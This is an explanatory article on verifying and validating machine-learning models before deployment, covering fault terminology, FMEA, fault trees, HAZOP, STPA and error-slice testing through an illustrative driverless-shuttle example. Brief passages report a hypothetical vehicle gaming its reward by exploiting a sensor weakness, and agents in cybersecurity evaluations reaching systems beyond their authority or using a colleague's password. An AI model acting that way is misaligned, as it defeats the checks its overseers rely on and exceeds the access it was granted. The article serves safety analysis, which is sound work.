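# Verification and validation of machine-learning models before deployment: fault modes, likelihood and severity of failure, and graceful degradation

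## What do fault, failure, verification and validation mean for a learned model?

Engineers verify and validate a system before it goes into use. Verification checks whether the system meets its stated specification, and validation checks whether it serves its intended purpose under the conditions of real use. Both practices were developed for hardware and conventional software, where a person designs each part and can say what it ought to do. A machine-learning model is instead produced by a training procedure that adjusts its numerical parameters, called weights, until its outputs fit a collection of examples. Such models now detect pedestrians for vehicles, read medical images, write text and carry out tasks on computers as agents. Before releasing a model, its builders need to know how it can go wrong, how often it will, how much harm would follow, and what the rest of the system should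 do when it happens.

The vocabulary for these questions comes from dependability engineering, the study of when people can justifiably trust a computing system. A joint committee of two professional bodies started work on common terms in 1980. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues in 2004, contains the version on which much later safety analysis is based.

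An invented example with illustrative numbers helps to distinguish the terms. A driverless shuttle travels through town at 8 metres a second, by day and after dark. A learned model, the detector, searches camera images for pedestrians, and a conventional program brakes when the detector reports one ahead. The shuttle encounters a pedestrian in its path about 10 times an hour. It may run late or skip a passenger stop, but it must stop in time for the pedestrian. Stopping in time is its critical property, a property that must hold even when the system has lost other functions.

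### From fault to failure

A fault is a defect that can cause an error. It may lie in the data, specification, training, model, software or hardware. An error is a wrong internal state or output that appears when something activates the fault. A failure occurs when the system stops delivering the service its users require.

A fault does not always cause an error, and an error does not always cause a failure. A fault stays dormant until an input activates it, and most internal faults, according to Avižienis and colleagues, alternate between dormant and active. An error may also disappear before anyone notices it. A redundant part may correct it, or the system may overwrite the wrong value or never use it. If the shuttle's detector misses a pedestrian in one camera frame and finds her in the next, the detector has made an error, but the shuttle still stops in time.

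Whether an event is a fault, an error or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the detector misses the pedestrian during the whole approach, it has failed at its own task. For the shuttle as a whole, the miss is an error in its internal state, and the shuttle fails only if it does not stop in time. For the braking program, which depends on the detector's output, the detector's failure is an external fault. This chain repeats at every boundary between components.

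Standards disagree on how to define fault and error. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows an international vocabulary in which a fault is the manifestation of an error, so the error comes before the fault rather than after it. Anyone comparing two safety documents should first check which order each one uses.

A failure mode is the way in which the delivered service goes wrong. Avižienis and colleagues separate failures of content from failures of timing, and failures that the system signals from those it does not. Missing a pedestrian is a content failure, while detecting one correctly but half a second late is a timing failure, since the shuttle travels 4 metres in that time at 8 metres a second. These categories also apply to generated text. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) counts both semantically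 incorrect text and an unreachable service as failures of an AI service. A *fault mode* is a kind of fault, at the start of the chain that leads to failure, and is described by where the fault enters and how it shows itself.

### Hazard, harm and risk

A failure does not always cause harm, so safety engineers look at hazards, which Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, defines as system states that lead to an accident under a particular set of worst-case surroundings. The shuttle is in a hazardous state when it is moving at full speed and its detector cannot pick out people ahead, even if the street is empty and no accident follows. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. For a language model whose completions encode bias against some groups, Khlaaf gives illustrative ratings of "critical" for severity and "occasional" (a probability between one in a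 thousand and one in ten) for likelihood.

Harm can also occur when every component works as designed. Leveson (2013), in *What is STPA?*, an introduction to a hazard analysis method, points out that many causes of accidents involve no failed or unreliable part. The shuttle might brake for a pedestrian exactly as designed, but so hard that a standing passenger falls. Khlaaf similarly complains that AI developers often treat a system as safe if it does what they intended. In system safety engineering, the analysis must also cover harm that arises from the intent itself.

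### Verification, validation and the "validation set"

The passenger's fall also shows the difference between verification and validation. The braking program met its specification, so it would have passed verification. But the specification left out the people on board, an omission that validation is meant to find. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report on how safety engineering has to change for learned components, describes verification as checking that the system is built correctly and validation as checking that it is the right system to build. Avižienis and colleagues use "validation" more narrowly, for checking the specification, but they also judge failure against what the system is for. A service that complies with its written specification can therefore still be unacceptable to its users. People may recognise such a failure only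 afterwards, from its consequences, and may dispute whether it was one.

In machine learning, "validation" has another meaning. A "validation set" is data that developers hold back from fitting the weights and use repeatedly to tune the training procedure. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, warn that this differs fundamentally from validation in software engineering, which is an independent assessment of whether a system meets its intended users' needs. The EU's AI Act uses the machine-learning sense. Its definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, is data used to evaluate a trained system and to tune the settings that training does not learn. High "validation accuracy" therefore does not show that anyone has validated the model for its purpose.

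Both checks require a defined operational domain, meaning the conditions under which the system is meant to work. The National Academies give the example of a driving system meant only for freeways, in daytime and good weather. Nobody has defined such a domain for a general-purpose model, and Khlaaf argues that this makes the model's risks intractable to evaluate because it has too many possible applications. She proposes that developers define an operational domain for these models too. That seems right as far as it goes, but developers would then have the difficult task of keeping users inside the domain.

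### Why a learned model fits the scheme badly

Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels amount to a pedestrian, so the examples have to serve as the specification. In the National Academies' account, the correct functioning of a learned component "is specified by its data". This specification is always incomplete, because no team can collect every possible camera image, let alone every image paired with every reading from a second sensor. Between the examples, builders assume smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get a response between their labels. The National Academies add that some learning algorithms have difficulty satisfying this assumption. It also offers little help with a night scene if nearly all the examples show daylight.

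A gap in the data also weakens verification, because test images from the same collection as the training images share that gap. If 1 percent of the pedestrians in the test set appear at night, a detector that finds every pedestrian by day and none after dark still finds 99 percent of them. The National Academies recommend that a separate team draw up its own data requirements and collect its own test data. This is sensible, but two teams can overlook the same thing, and the National Academies acknowledge that some assumptions behind a model's validity cannot be checked before deployment.

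Builders can still write requirements above the level of single images. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, expresses them as a contract. Let A(i) mean that input i satisfies the assumptions about the operational domain and the rest of the system, and let G(i, M(i)) mean that the learned system's output M(i) satisfies the guarantees. The contract is:

for every input i, if A(i) holds, then G(i, M(i)) holds.

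"Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to serve as a guarantee. The writer must specify which characteristics make something a pedestrian, at what distance and behind how much cover the detector must find one, and how many consecutive misses the vehicle can tolerate. Even then, no one can prove that a realistic system meets the contract for all inputs. Burton instead requires the guarantees to hold with at least a stated probability among inputs that satisfy the assumptions, P(G | A) ≥ AC, where AC is the acceptance criterion. Calculating this probability requires the operational profile, the distribution of inputs in use, which builders never know exactly.

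A perception contract is a simpler mathematical description meant to contain everything the learned component might output over some range of surroundings. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports that earlier researchers built such contracts from data and used them to prove that a car stays within its lane. The proof is rigorous given the contract. But the researchers checked empirically, on input-output data, whether the real component conforms to the contract, so incomplete data still limits the guarantee.

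Finding the defect is hard for a different reason. In an ordinary program, an engineer can trace a wrong result back through the control flow to the statement that produced it. In a deep-learning program the weights determine the output, as *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) explains, and a bug may originate in the program code, the underlying software framework or the data. The engineer has no line of code such as "ignore dim figures" to correct. The usual repair is to change the data and retrain the model, which may alter its output on inputs unrelated to the fault. Avižienis and colleagues ask that verification be repeated after any correction, and for a retrained model there is no obvious part of the verification that the team could safely skip.

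A learned model can also give wrong outputs when no part of it is broken. According to *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software*, a misclassification does not necessarily indicate a bug, because a statistical model cannot guarantee perfect accuracy. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) observes that many experts would as readily call such errors features of machine learning as bugs. The National Academies attribute the errors to both the statistical nature of the models and incomplete sensing, as when one object hides another.

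Whether an error like this has a fault behind it is partly a matter of judgement, since Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. If a parked van hides a pedestrian completely, no camera model could find her, and the fault, if there is one, lies in a design that lets the shuttle pass vans at 8 metres a second. If she stands in view under a street lamp and the detector misses her because it was trained on too few examples like her, the fault more plausibly lies in the training data. It is most useful to place the fault where somebody could have changed something, and to ask whether the resulting errors exceed what the requirement allows.

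### Insufficiencies in the part of faults

Burton fits this second kind of case into the older chain. Conventional functional-safety standards deal with malfunctions, such as a hardware breakdown or a software bug. A newer road-vehicle standard, ISO 21448, covers functional insufficiencies, where the system runs as built but does not perform well enough for the situation. In Burton's account, a cause such as a limitation of the training data or model architecture leaves an insufficiency in the trained model. A triggering condition in the input exposes the insufficiency, and the model produces an erroneous output. If post-processing does not sufficiently compensate for that output, an unsafe action can follow, which Burton calls a safety-related failure. The insufficiency corresponds to a dormant fault, and the triggering condition corresponds to the input that activates it.

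Burton's model covers supervised learning, in which people label the training examples, but he expects that others could adapt it to other kinds of learning. He also warns that the causal analysis suffers when nobody can explain a learned model's results. Engineers may see the erroneous outputs but only be able to guess at the insufficiency that caused them.

The shuttle shows how the pieces fit. Its builders collected most of their training images by day, although the operational domain includes the night.

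| Link in the chain | In the shuttle | What could have broken the chain there |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the data | Few night images in training | Checking the data's coverage against the operational domain; collecting night images |
| Insufficiency: a dormant fault in the model | Weak detection of dimly lit people | Measuring the miss rate on night images separately, before release |
| Triggering condition | A pedestrian in dark clothes in the path after sunset | Restricting the shuttle to daylight; stronger headlights |
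| Error in the shuttle | The detector reports a clear road, frame after frame | Comparing the camera's result with radar |
| Failure of the shuttle | It does not stop in time | Driving more slowly after dark |
| Harm | It hits the pedestrian | Only her own reaction or luck; a lower speed makes the injury less severe |

Some of these breaks are weaker than others. A filter that uses neighbouring frames to bridge a missed one copes well with sporadic errors, but Burton notes that consecutive errors may be harder to detect. A shortage of night images is likely to cause consecutive errors, since every frame of a night approach is dark. Restricting the shuttle to daylight removes the trigger, provided that the shuttle can detect when it has left its operational domain. The National Academies caution that a learned component used for this detection will also make errors.

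Lower speed helps whatever the cause of the missed detection. With reaction time t and deceleration a, a vehicle at speed v needs a distance of vt + v²/2a to stop. Slowing from 8 to 4 metres a second halves the first term and quarters the second, so a detector that recognises a dim figure only at close range may still do so in time for the vehicle to stop. Slowing down is one form of fallback, a simpler behaviour that takes over when the system cannot rely on its main one. To trigger it, the shuttle must detect that it is dark or that its detector's output is uncertain. Burton acknowledges that some errors, including missed detections, may have no effective countermeasure during operation. The training data and the design must then meet the whole requirement.

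## Which faults can a model have, and how are they listed before testing?

The shuttle's builders could have counted their night images before training, but only if someone had thought to ask about night conditions. Engineers therefore list the faults they can think of, and what each might cause, before testing begins. Testers use the list to decide where to look, and designers use it to decide which faults the system must survive. The list can include only faults that engineers have met before or can imagine, and the methods for drawing one up differ mainly in how they help engineers think of faults.

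### Where faults enter

A fault can enter a system at any point from the first statement of its purpose to its daily operation. The examples here come from the shuttle, except the last, which concerns an agent.

| Point of entry | Example of a fault | How it shows itself |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Nobody states that "pedestrian" includes a wheelchair user | The detector passes its tests and overlooks her |
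| Data collection | Nearly all images come from day shifts | Misses cluster after dark |
| Labels | Annotators mark reflections in shop windows as people | The shuttle brakes for nobody |
| Training code | The program reads images in the wrong format | Accuracy drops, often without an error message |
| Training objective | A missed pedestrian costs the model no more than a false alarm | The detector misses people to avoid false alarms |
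| Trained model: shortcut | The detector relies on crossing stripes to recognise people | It misses people who cross elsewhere |
| Trained model: miscalibration | The detector's confidence does not match its accuracy | It makes wrong reports with high confidence |
| Serving software | Camera frames queue up when the processor is busy | Correct detections arrive too late |
| Hardware | Dirt covers part of the lens, or a chip corrupts a weight | Errors come and go with no change in the model |
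| Tools and permissions | An agent that only needs to read files can also delete them | One mistaken step destroys data |

Faults in training code are hard to notice because the program often runs anyway. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, quote a developer whose program read its data with the dimensions in the wrong order. The developer never understood how it still ran.

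A fault in the objective can make a model behave in ways its designers did not intend. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines how well the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles applies to machine learning. It describes a hypothetical vehicle that loses reward for driving too close to other cars. The vehicle could avoid the penalty by exploiting a weakness in its sensors so that it no longer registers how close the cars are.

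Shortcuts and miscalibration usually result from something earlier in the process. A shortcut is a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data. The detector might learn that crossing stripes indicate people because the builders photographed most pedestrians at crossings. A detector is miscalibrated if, for instance, only 70 of every 100 detections it reports at 90 percent confidence are real people. These faults should have their own entries because a tester can observe a shortcut without knowing which part of the data produced it.

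Bugs in the serving software, which runs the trained model for users, can spoil a sound model's output, as several did at Anthropic in 2025. An agent can also fail because of faults in the software that turns the model's text into actions. *When Agents Fail* (2026) distinguishes parsing bugs, where this software misreads the model's output, from prompting bugs, where it sends the model incomplete or incorrect instructions. Permissions need a separate check, because a mistaken delete command does damage only if the agent has permission to delete.

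### What developers' bug reports contain

Engineers can start from lists of faults that other developers have encountered. Humbatova and colleagues examined 1,059 items from the code-hosting site GitHub and the programming forum Stack Overflow, all about three popular deep-learning frameworks, which are software libraries for building and training networks. Only 149 items described a fault specific to deep learning. The researchers then interviewed 20 developers and academics and took 226 more instances from the transcripts. They sorted all 375 into 92 types under five headings: the model's structure, the shape and format of its inputs, training, the use of graphics processors, and calls to the framework's functions.

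The interviews produced a very different list from the websites. An array with the wrong dimensions came up 21 times online and 5 times in interviews. A shortage of training data never came up online but came up 14 times in interviews, and wrong labels came up once online and 12 times in interviews. This makes sense, because posting a question online can't solve a data shortage. A team relying on code repositories alone would therefore have missed many of the data faults, which may be the most serious. In a follow-up survey of 21 other developers, 95 percent had encountered problems with training data, and 61 percent of those called them critical.

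This taxonomy predates today's language models and agents. It also counts reports rather than faults per finished model, so it does not show how likely a new project is to contain each fault. The reports also need checking. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) tried to reproduce 58 faulty models that other researchers had collected from the same two websites, and kept only 9. It discarded models that did not match the original report, did not show the fault, or did not improve significantly with the published repair.

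A more recent study of agents, *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026), collected 13,602 bug reports and fixes from 40 software projects and analysed a sample of 385. It found 34 types of fault in four groups: infrastructure and reliability (155 faults), reasoning and control (86), context and memory (67), and tools and integration (62). These counts add up to 370, not 385. The most common root cause, at 28.0 percent, was mismatched data formats, as when the model's free-form output does not fit the format the next program requires. Changes in outside software libraries accounted for another 21.9 percent. Most of the 145 practitioners surveyed said the list covered the faults they had met, though some wanted more on coordination between agents.

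Another common problem is that an agent works from the wrong information. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) sorts 409 bugs by root cause. In 24 of them, the framework mishandled the agent's context, which includes its conversation history, tasks and tools. In 10 of these, the framework failed to pass the context on or to keep it separate, so different steps or agents worked from stale or inconsistent information.

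Such a fault may not stop the program. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (2026) reports that crashes make up 5.50 percent of symptoms in agent frameworks, against 51.40 percent in deep-learning frameworks, and warns that testing only for crashes will miss most agent bugs. But the share of crashes seems to depend on how researchers classify symptoms. In Shah and colleagues' sample, about a third of the symptoms are runtime errors and unhandled exceptions, many of which would stop a program.

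Studies of bug reports also reveal little about the model's own judgement, because an agent's foolish plan may have no fix in the code.

### Failure mode and effects analysis, step by step

Engineers often use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to work out which known faults matter for a particular system. The US military developed the method in 1949, and Ford later adapted it for cars. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) divides it into four stages. Analysts identify how a component or process can go wrong, establish the causes and effects of each fault, rank the faults by risk, and act on the worst.

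A process FMEA examines the steps by which people make a product. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, apply this version to machine learning. They work at Torc Robotics, which develops autonomous vehicles, and TÜV Rheinland, which tests and certifies products. They divide development into 11 steps:

1. Specify which data the model needs
2. Gather the data
3. Import the data into storage
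4. Check the quality of the data
5. Clean and transform the data
6. Train the model
7. Adjust its settings
8. Evaluate its strengths and weaknesses
9. Put it into service
10. Confirm that it performs well on unseen data
11. Study how it performs in use

Each step comes with a list of potential failures and mitigations. At step 9, for example, the team may be unable to undo a faulty release, and the mitigation is a function that restores an earlier version. Avižienis and colleagues would call most of these "failures" faults.

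A team with members from several disciplines takes one step at a time. Using guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little", it asks how the step could go wrong. For each answer it records the cause, the effect on the whole product and any control already in place. It then gives three scores, usually from 1 to 10. Severity rates the effect, and occurrence rates how likely the cause is. Detection rates how likely the existing controls are to miss the problem, so a high score is bad. The product of the three is the risk priority number (RPN):

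RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

The following two rows are for the shuttle. All the scores are illustrative.

| Column | Night images | Reflections |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline step | 2. Gather the data | 5. Clean and transform the data |
| Guide word | Too little | Incorrect |
| Failure mode | Few pedestrians at night in the training set | Labels mark reflections as pedestrians |
| Cause | Drivers collected images on day shifts | The labelling instructions do not mention reflections |
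| Effect on the shuttle | It misses a dimly lit pedestrian and does not stop in time | It brakes hard for a shop window, and a standing passenger falls |
| Severity | 9 | 4 |
| Current control | The data request mentions night driving but sets no quota; the test images come from the same drives | A second annotator checks the labels, using the same instructions |
| Occurrence | 3 | 7 |
| Detection | 8 | 8 |
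| RPN | 9 × 3 × 8 = 216 | 4 × 7 × 8 = 224 |
| Recommended action | Set a quota of night images; measure the miss rate on them separately | Rewrite the instructions; relabel a sample |
| Owner | Head of data collection | Head of labelling |

Both rows score badly on detection because each check shares the defect that it is meant to find.

After making changes, the team scores the row again. A quota of night images might reduce the occurrence score to 2, and a separate night test might reduce the detection score to 3, which gives 9 × 2 × 3 = 54. Severity stays at 9 because better data don't reduce the harm when the detector does miss a pedestrian.

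Some of the mitigations that Schmitt and colleagues suggest are a poor match for the failures they are meant to address. For inadequate feature engineering (a poor choice or construction of the model's input variables), they suggest keeping records of how the team transformed the data. Records may help someone find the mistake later, but they do not correct it. They also leave a worked demonstration of their template to future work, so for now it is best treated as a checklist.

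### Why the risk priority number can misrank

The reflection problem ranks first by RPN in the shuttle table, so a team that could take only one action would protect passengers from falls before it protected pedestrians from being hit. A less severe fault can also outrank a more severe one in real analyses. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* describes an FMEA at a UK lung radiotherapy centre. Coaching a patient's breathing unnecessarily scored 5 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 10 for detection, giving an RPN of 400. Overriding a failed check of the radiation dose was much more severe, but its scores of 9, 4 and 10 gave an RPN of only 360.

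This happens because the scores are ordinal, meaning they give an order but no distances. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Any other labels in the same order would be equally valid. If the shuttle team labeled its ten severity levels 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100, the squares of the old labels, the night row would score 81 × 3 × 8 = 1,944 and the reflection row 16 × 7 × 8 = 896. This would reverse their ranking even though the team's assessment of the faults hadn't changed.

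Disagreement between scorers adds to the problem. At the radiotherapy centre, staff first scored 34 failure modes separately. For 17 of them, the scores for severity, occurrence or detection differed by more than 5 points, and the staff had to agree on final scores in a meeting. In the shuttle table, even a one-point change in the night row's occurrence score, from 3 to 4, raises the row's total from 216 to 288, well above the reflection row's.

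Multiplying the scores would be sound if the team had measured both the probability of failure and the amount of harm, but it has rarely measured either before testing. As a precaution, the team can check each score as well as the product. *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety* reports that pharmacists at a Sri Lankan hospital discussed corrective measures for any failure mode that scored three or more on any one scale. A rule like this keeps a severe but rare failure on the list even if its other scores are low.

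### Extending FMEA to agents

The 11 steps cover how people build a model, but an agent can also fail in how it uses its tools and authority. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) sorts such failures into four levels.

| Level | Examples of what goes wrong | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | Wrong prediction, miscalibration, slow response, broken data format | Validation, drift monitoring, checking of sources |
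| 2. Operational loop | Wrong tool, stale memory, endless retries, failure to stop | Validators, rollback, escalation to a person |
| 3. Agentic conduct | Action outside the agent's authority, breach of privacy | Minimal permissions, independent checks on actions, kill switches |
| 4. Network and governance | Facts lost between agents, errors that spread, weak oversight | Independent verification, circuit breakers |

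Levels 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. At level 2, analysts ask whether the agent carried out its checks and stopped when it should have, and at level 3, whether it had the authority to do what it did. An agent that retries a permitted query ten thousand times fails only at level 2. An agent that uses a colleague's password to run a query fails at level 3, even if it gets the answer on the first attempt.

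One incident can involve every level. Pan and colleagues point to recent cybersecurity evaluations in which agents reached real systems outside the test environment. The agents found an open network route (level 1), continued past the intended boundary (level 2), and affected systems they had no authority to touch (level 3). The people in charge had not overseen the environment well enough (level 4).

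The AI-FMEA table lists each failure mode's level, typical causes, warning signs and controls. Unsafe actions, for example, can come from ambiguous instructions, excessive permissions or a mistaken target. The warning signs include attempts to obtain credentials or run destructive commands, and the controls include asking a person to confirm. The table doesn't list effects or give scores, so each team still has to work out how a failure would affect its own users.

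### Fault trees, HAZOP and STPA

FMEA normally considers one defect at a time and works forward to its effects. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) notes the further difficulty of choosing a representative set of scenes in which to examine those effects for a driverless vehicle. Safety engineers also have methods that don't start from a defect, and each tends to expose problems that the others miss.

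FMEA's strength is that it makes analysts examine steps that people rarely associate with accidents, such as labelling. The shuttle team might learn that annotators skip people who appear very small in the images to save time. The detector would learn to ignore people in the distance as a result. Analysts who start from the finished vehicle have little reason to look at how the annotators work.

A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from an unwanted event back to its causes. The analyst writes the event at the top, such as "the shuttle does not stop in time", and asks what could cause it. An OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. The analyst repeats the question for each cause until reaching basic events, then looks for the smallest combinations of them that lead to the top event. Suppose the builders add a radar,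 so that either sensor can trigger the brakes. The tree now has an AND gate, because the camera and the radar must both miss the pedestrian. If both sensors share a power supply, the loss of that supply appears on both branches, showing that a single event can disable both sensors. In an FMEA, the loss of either sensor could look harmless because the other one covers for it.

Chemical engineers devised the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, for pipes and vessels. Analysts take each flow in the design and apply guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "early" and "late". In the shuttle, one such flow is the list of pedestrians that the detector sends to the braking program. Applying "more" to this list leads the analysts to consider what happens when there are more people than the designers expected. If the list has room for 20 entries and a school class of 30 crosses the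 road, the nearest child may not be on it. Analysts who asked only how the detector can fail would probably miss this case, because the detector found all 30 children.

STPA, the hazard analysis method that Leveson and Thomas describe, looks for unsafe control actions. Analysts name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller receives. For every control action, they ask four things:

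- Is it dangerous if the controller does not give it?
- Is it dangerous if the controller gives it?
- Can it come too early, too late or in the wrong order?
- Can it stop too soon or go on too long?

Asking the last question about the shuttle's brakes reveals a serious problem. The shuttle stops for a pedestrian, who walks up to the front bumper and bends down to pick something up, out of the camera's view. The detector correctly finds nobody in the image, and the braking program releases the brakes, as its specification requires. Every part has worked as designed, so an analysis that looks for broken parts would miss the problem. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) makes the same contrast, noting that STPA does not focus on reliability, failures or likelihood. STPA therefore doesn't rank its findings, and the team has to judge their importance in some other way.

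A skilled analyst could reach any of these findings with any of the methods. But people under time pressure mostly answer the questions a method includes, so a team that has the resources for two methods should choose two that start from different questions. FMEA and STPA are a good pair for a learned component.

### Is every fault just a higher error rate?

Salay and colleagues doubt that machine learning needs special failure analysis. They accept that some faults are specific to it, such as a poor training set, but argue that these faults can only raise the error rate of the finished component, and that the resulting failure is always an incorrect output for some input. Most ordinary software fails in the same way, so they argue that the existing recommendations for failure analysis should apply.

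The argument is strong for a component like the detector. The braking program receives only the detector's reports, so a fault in the data or the code can affect it only through errors in those reports. Measuring those errors also catches the effects of faults that nobody listed.

However, a single error rate leaves out much of what determines harm. For illustration, two detectors might each miss a pedestrian in 1 percent of camera frames, including the last five frames in which a detection would still let the shuttle stop. If detector A's misses are independent, the chance that it misses all five frames is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. Detector B's misses cluster, so it misses 1 percent of pedestrians in all five frames and the rest in none. With 10 pedestrians in its path every hour, a shuttle with detector B fails to stop in time about once every 10 hours. A shortage of night images is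 likely to produce a detector like B.

Errors can also be classified by whether they overestimate or underestimate the danger, as *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) does. The paper counts an error as relevant to safety only if it changes what the vehicle decides to do, so a false alarm in the next lane may not count.

The argument works less well for agents. An agent can complete its task correctly after using a credential it had no permission to use. An error rate that counts this forbidden step together with spelling mistakes would be of little use, even if both can be called incorrect outputs.

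The rest of the standard carries over only in part. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) later assessed the same standard in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. They calculated the share of its recommended methods that remain usable, giving more weight to the more strongly recommended ones. Without a specification, only about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain usable. If there is a specification but nobody can interpret the model, almost all the testing methods remain usable, but only about a quarter of the verification methods do.

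Salay and colleagues seem right that a detector needs only a short list of failure modes. The fault catalogue is still useful for deciding how to break down the error rate, for example by time of day.

### Can anyone trace a training fault to harm?

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) reports the work of a group of certification and machine-learning specialists from the aviation, rail and car industries. The group searched the development process for faults, which it defined as any human actions or choices that could affect the safety of the system. One simple example is setting all of a network's weights to zero before training. The neurons in a layer then all receive the same adjustments and never learn to respond to different features.

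The group intended to trace each such fault to its effect on safety. It found this "intractable in practice" because the training phase is too opaque and complex. It therefore turned to eight intermediate goals, which it calls High-Level Properties. These include data quality, robustness, explainability and verifiability. The group considers them necessary for certification but not sufficient.

This was one group's experience with supervised learning and does not prove that the task is impossible. It is still a problem for FMEA, because scoring severity requires this step. The shuttle team scored the shortage of night images 9 because the story of how it could lead to an accident was plausible, without deriving the accident from the data. Intermediate properties such as robustness help only in part, since a robust detector treats similar images alike but can still miss everyone in dark clothes.

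A practical compromise is to split the chain at something the builders can measure, because they cannot use the number of night images in the training set to calculate how many pedestrians the shuttle will hit. They can train the detector and measure how often it misses people at night, and the vehicle engineers can work out what a miss leads to at 8 metres a second. The builders can also add or remove night images and retrain to see how the miss rate changes. Retraining is expensive, so it is worth doing only for the most worrying rows.

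### Would another team write the same list?

There is little evidence on this question. Hospitals have studied their own use of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), and their experience probably applies to other fields. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) had two teams each analyse the use of the same two antibiotics, then checked the results in four ways, including observing the real process and comparing the findings with the hospital's incident reports. Model builders could similarly watch how annotators work and compare the FMEA with later test failures.

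Some analyses never take place. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents. Staff proposed 19 topics and completed 8 analyses. Lack of time prevented 7 of the others.

*Beyond the ML Model* (2023) describes three FMEA and three STPA analyses of the development of text-to-image models. Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours. Because the same person led both sets, ideas from one could carry over to the other, so the comparison cannot show what separate teams would have found.

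*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares ordinary STPA with DeepSTPA, an extension that also covers the development process and the finer functions of the learned component. Ordinary STPA found only some of the hazards that DeepSTPA found, but DeepSTPA took longer and was more complex. The authors acknowledge that this is unsurprising, because DeepSTPA models more control actions. Since they devised DeepSTPA themselves, an independent trial would carry more weight.

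*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement was made in hindsight, and the study had no second team using another method for comparison.

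The shuttle's builders could have two people fill in the FMEA separately, then compare their rows before discussing them. If many rows appear on only one list, there are probably other faults that neither person thought of.

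## How does testing find failures that nobody listed?

Suppose nobody on the shuttle team thought of umbrellas. The team tests the detector on images of 10,000 pedestrians, 50 of whom are holding open umbrellas. The detector misses 30 of those 50 people and 70 of the other 9,950. That makes 100 misses in all, so the team reports that the detector finds 99 percent of pedestrians. (These and later shuttle numbers are illustrative.)

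Suppose it rains and 40 percent of the people on the street put up umbrellas. If the detector still misses 60 percent of them and 0.7 percent of everyone else, its overall miss rate is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 0.7, or about 24 percent. The 99 percent figure holds only on streets with the same mix of people as the test set. The average can also improve while the problem gets worse. If a retrained detector misses all 50 people with umbrellas in the test set but only 40 of the others, total misses fall from 100 to 90.

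Averages can also hide failures that affect particular groups of people. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight pedestrian detectors on four collections of street images after labelling the people in them by age and gender. The miss rate was on average 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The miss rates for men and women differed by only 1.19 points overall, but at night the detectors missed women significantly more often. These detectors are now several years old, but the gender result illustrates a general difficulty, because the gap became clear only when the researchers looked at gender and time of day together.

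### Looking for patterns in the errors

Testers call a subset of the data a slice if its members share some feature, such as umbrellas. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), a slice S counts as an error slice if the model's average loss on it (a measure of how wrong the outputs are) exceeds the average over all the data by more than a chosen margin ε:

E[loss | S] > E[loss] + ε

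The slice should also be coherent enough for a person to interpret. Without that condition, the set of all images the model got wrong would qualify, and nobody would learn anything from it.

The simplest way to find error slices is to tag every image with attributes and compute the error rate for each combination. The number of combinations grows quickly, so 20 yes-or-no attributes give 760 pairs of values and 9,120 triples. *HiBug2* (2025), which describes a tool of this kind, points out that adding an attribute can never make a slice larger, so a tester can stop subdividing once a slice becomes too small. A low error rate is not a reason to stop, because the slice may contain a smaller one with a very high error rate. Error rates for very small slices are also unreliable, since among thousands of combinations a few will have two misses in three images by chance.

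Tags describe relations between objects poorly. For example, "bicycle" and "partly hidden" do not express that a person is standing in front of the bicycle. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model to write candidate explanations as phrases, some from general knowledge and some from descriptions of the test images. A second model scores how well each object fits each phrase, and a statistical test keeps a phrase only if the detector's errors increase with the score. Three computer-vision researchers defined a set of real error slices by hand for comparison. Of the ten examples GH-ESD ranked highest for each slice, 73 percent belonged there, against 63 percent for HiBug2. The test rejected the phrase about very distant cars because their errors showed no consistent trend, and it was inconclusive for cars behind trees because there were too few of them.

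The same problem arises with text. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), a person says whether individual examples belong to a suspected slice, and the program uses the answers to refine the slice. The paper tests this on toxic comment classification.

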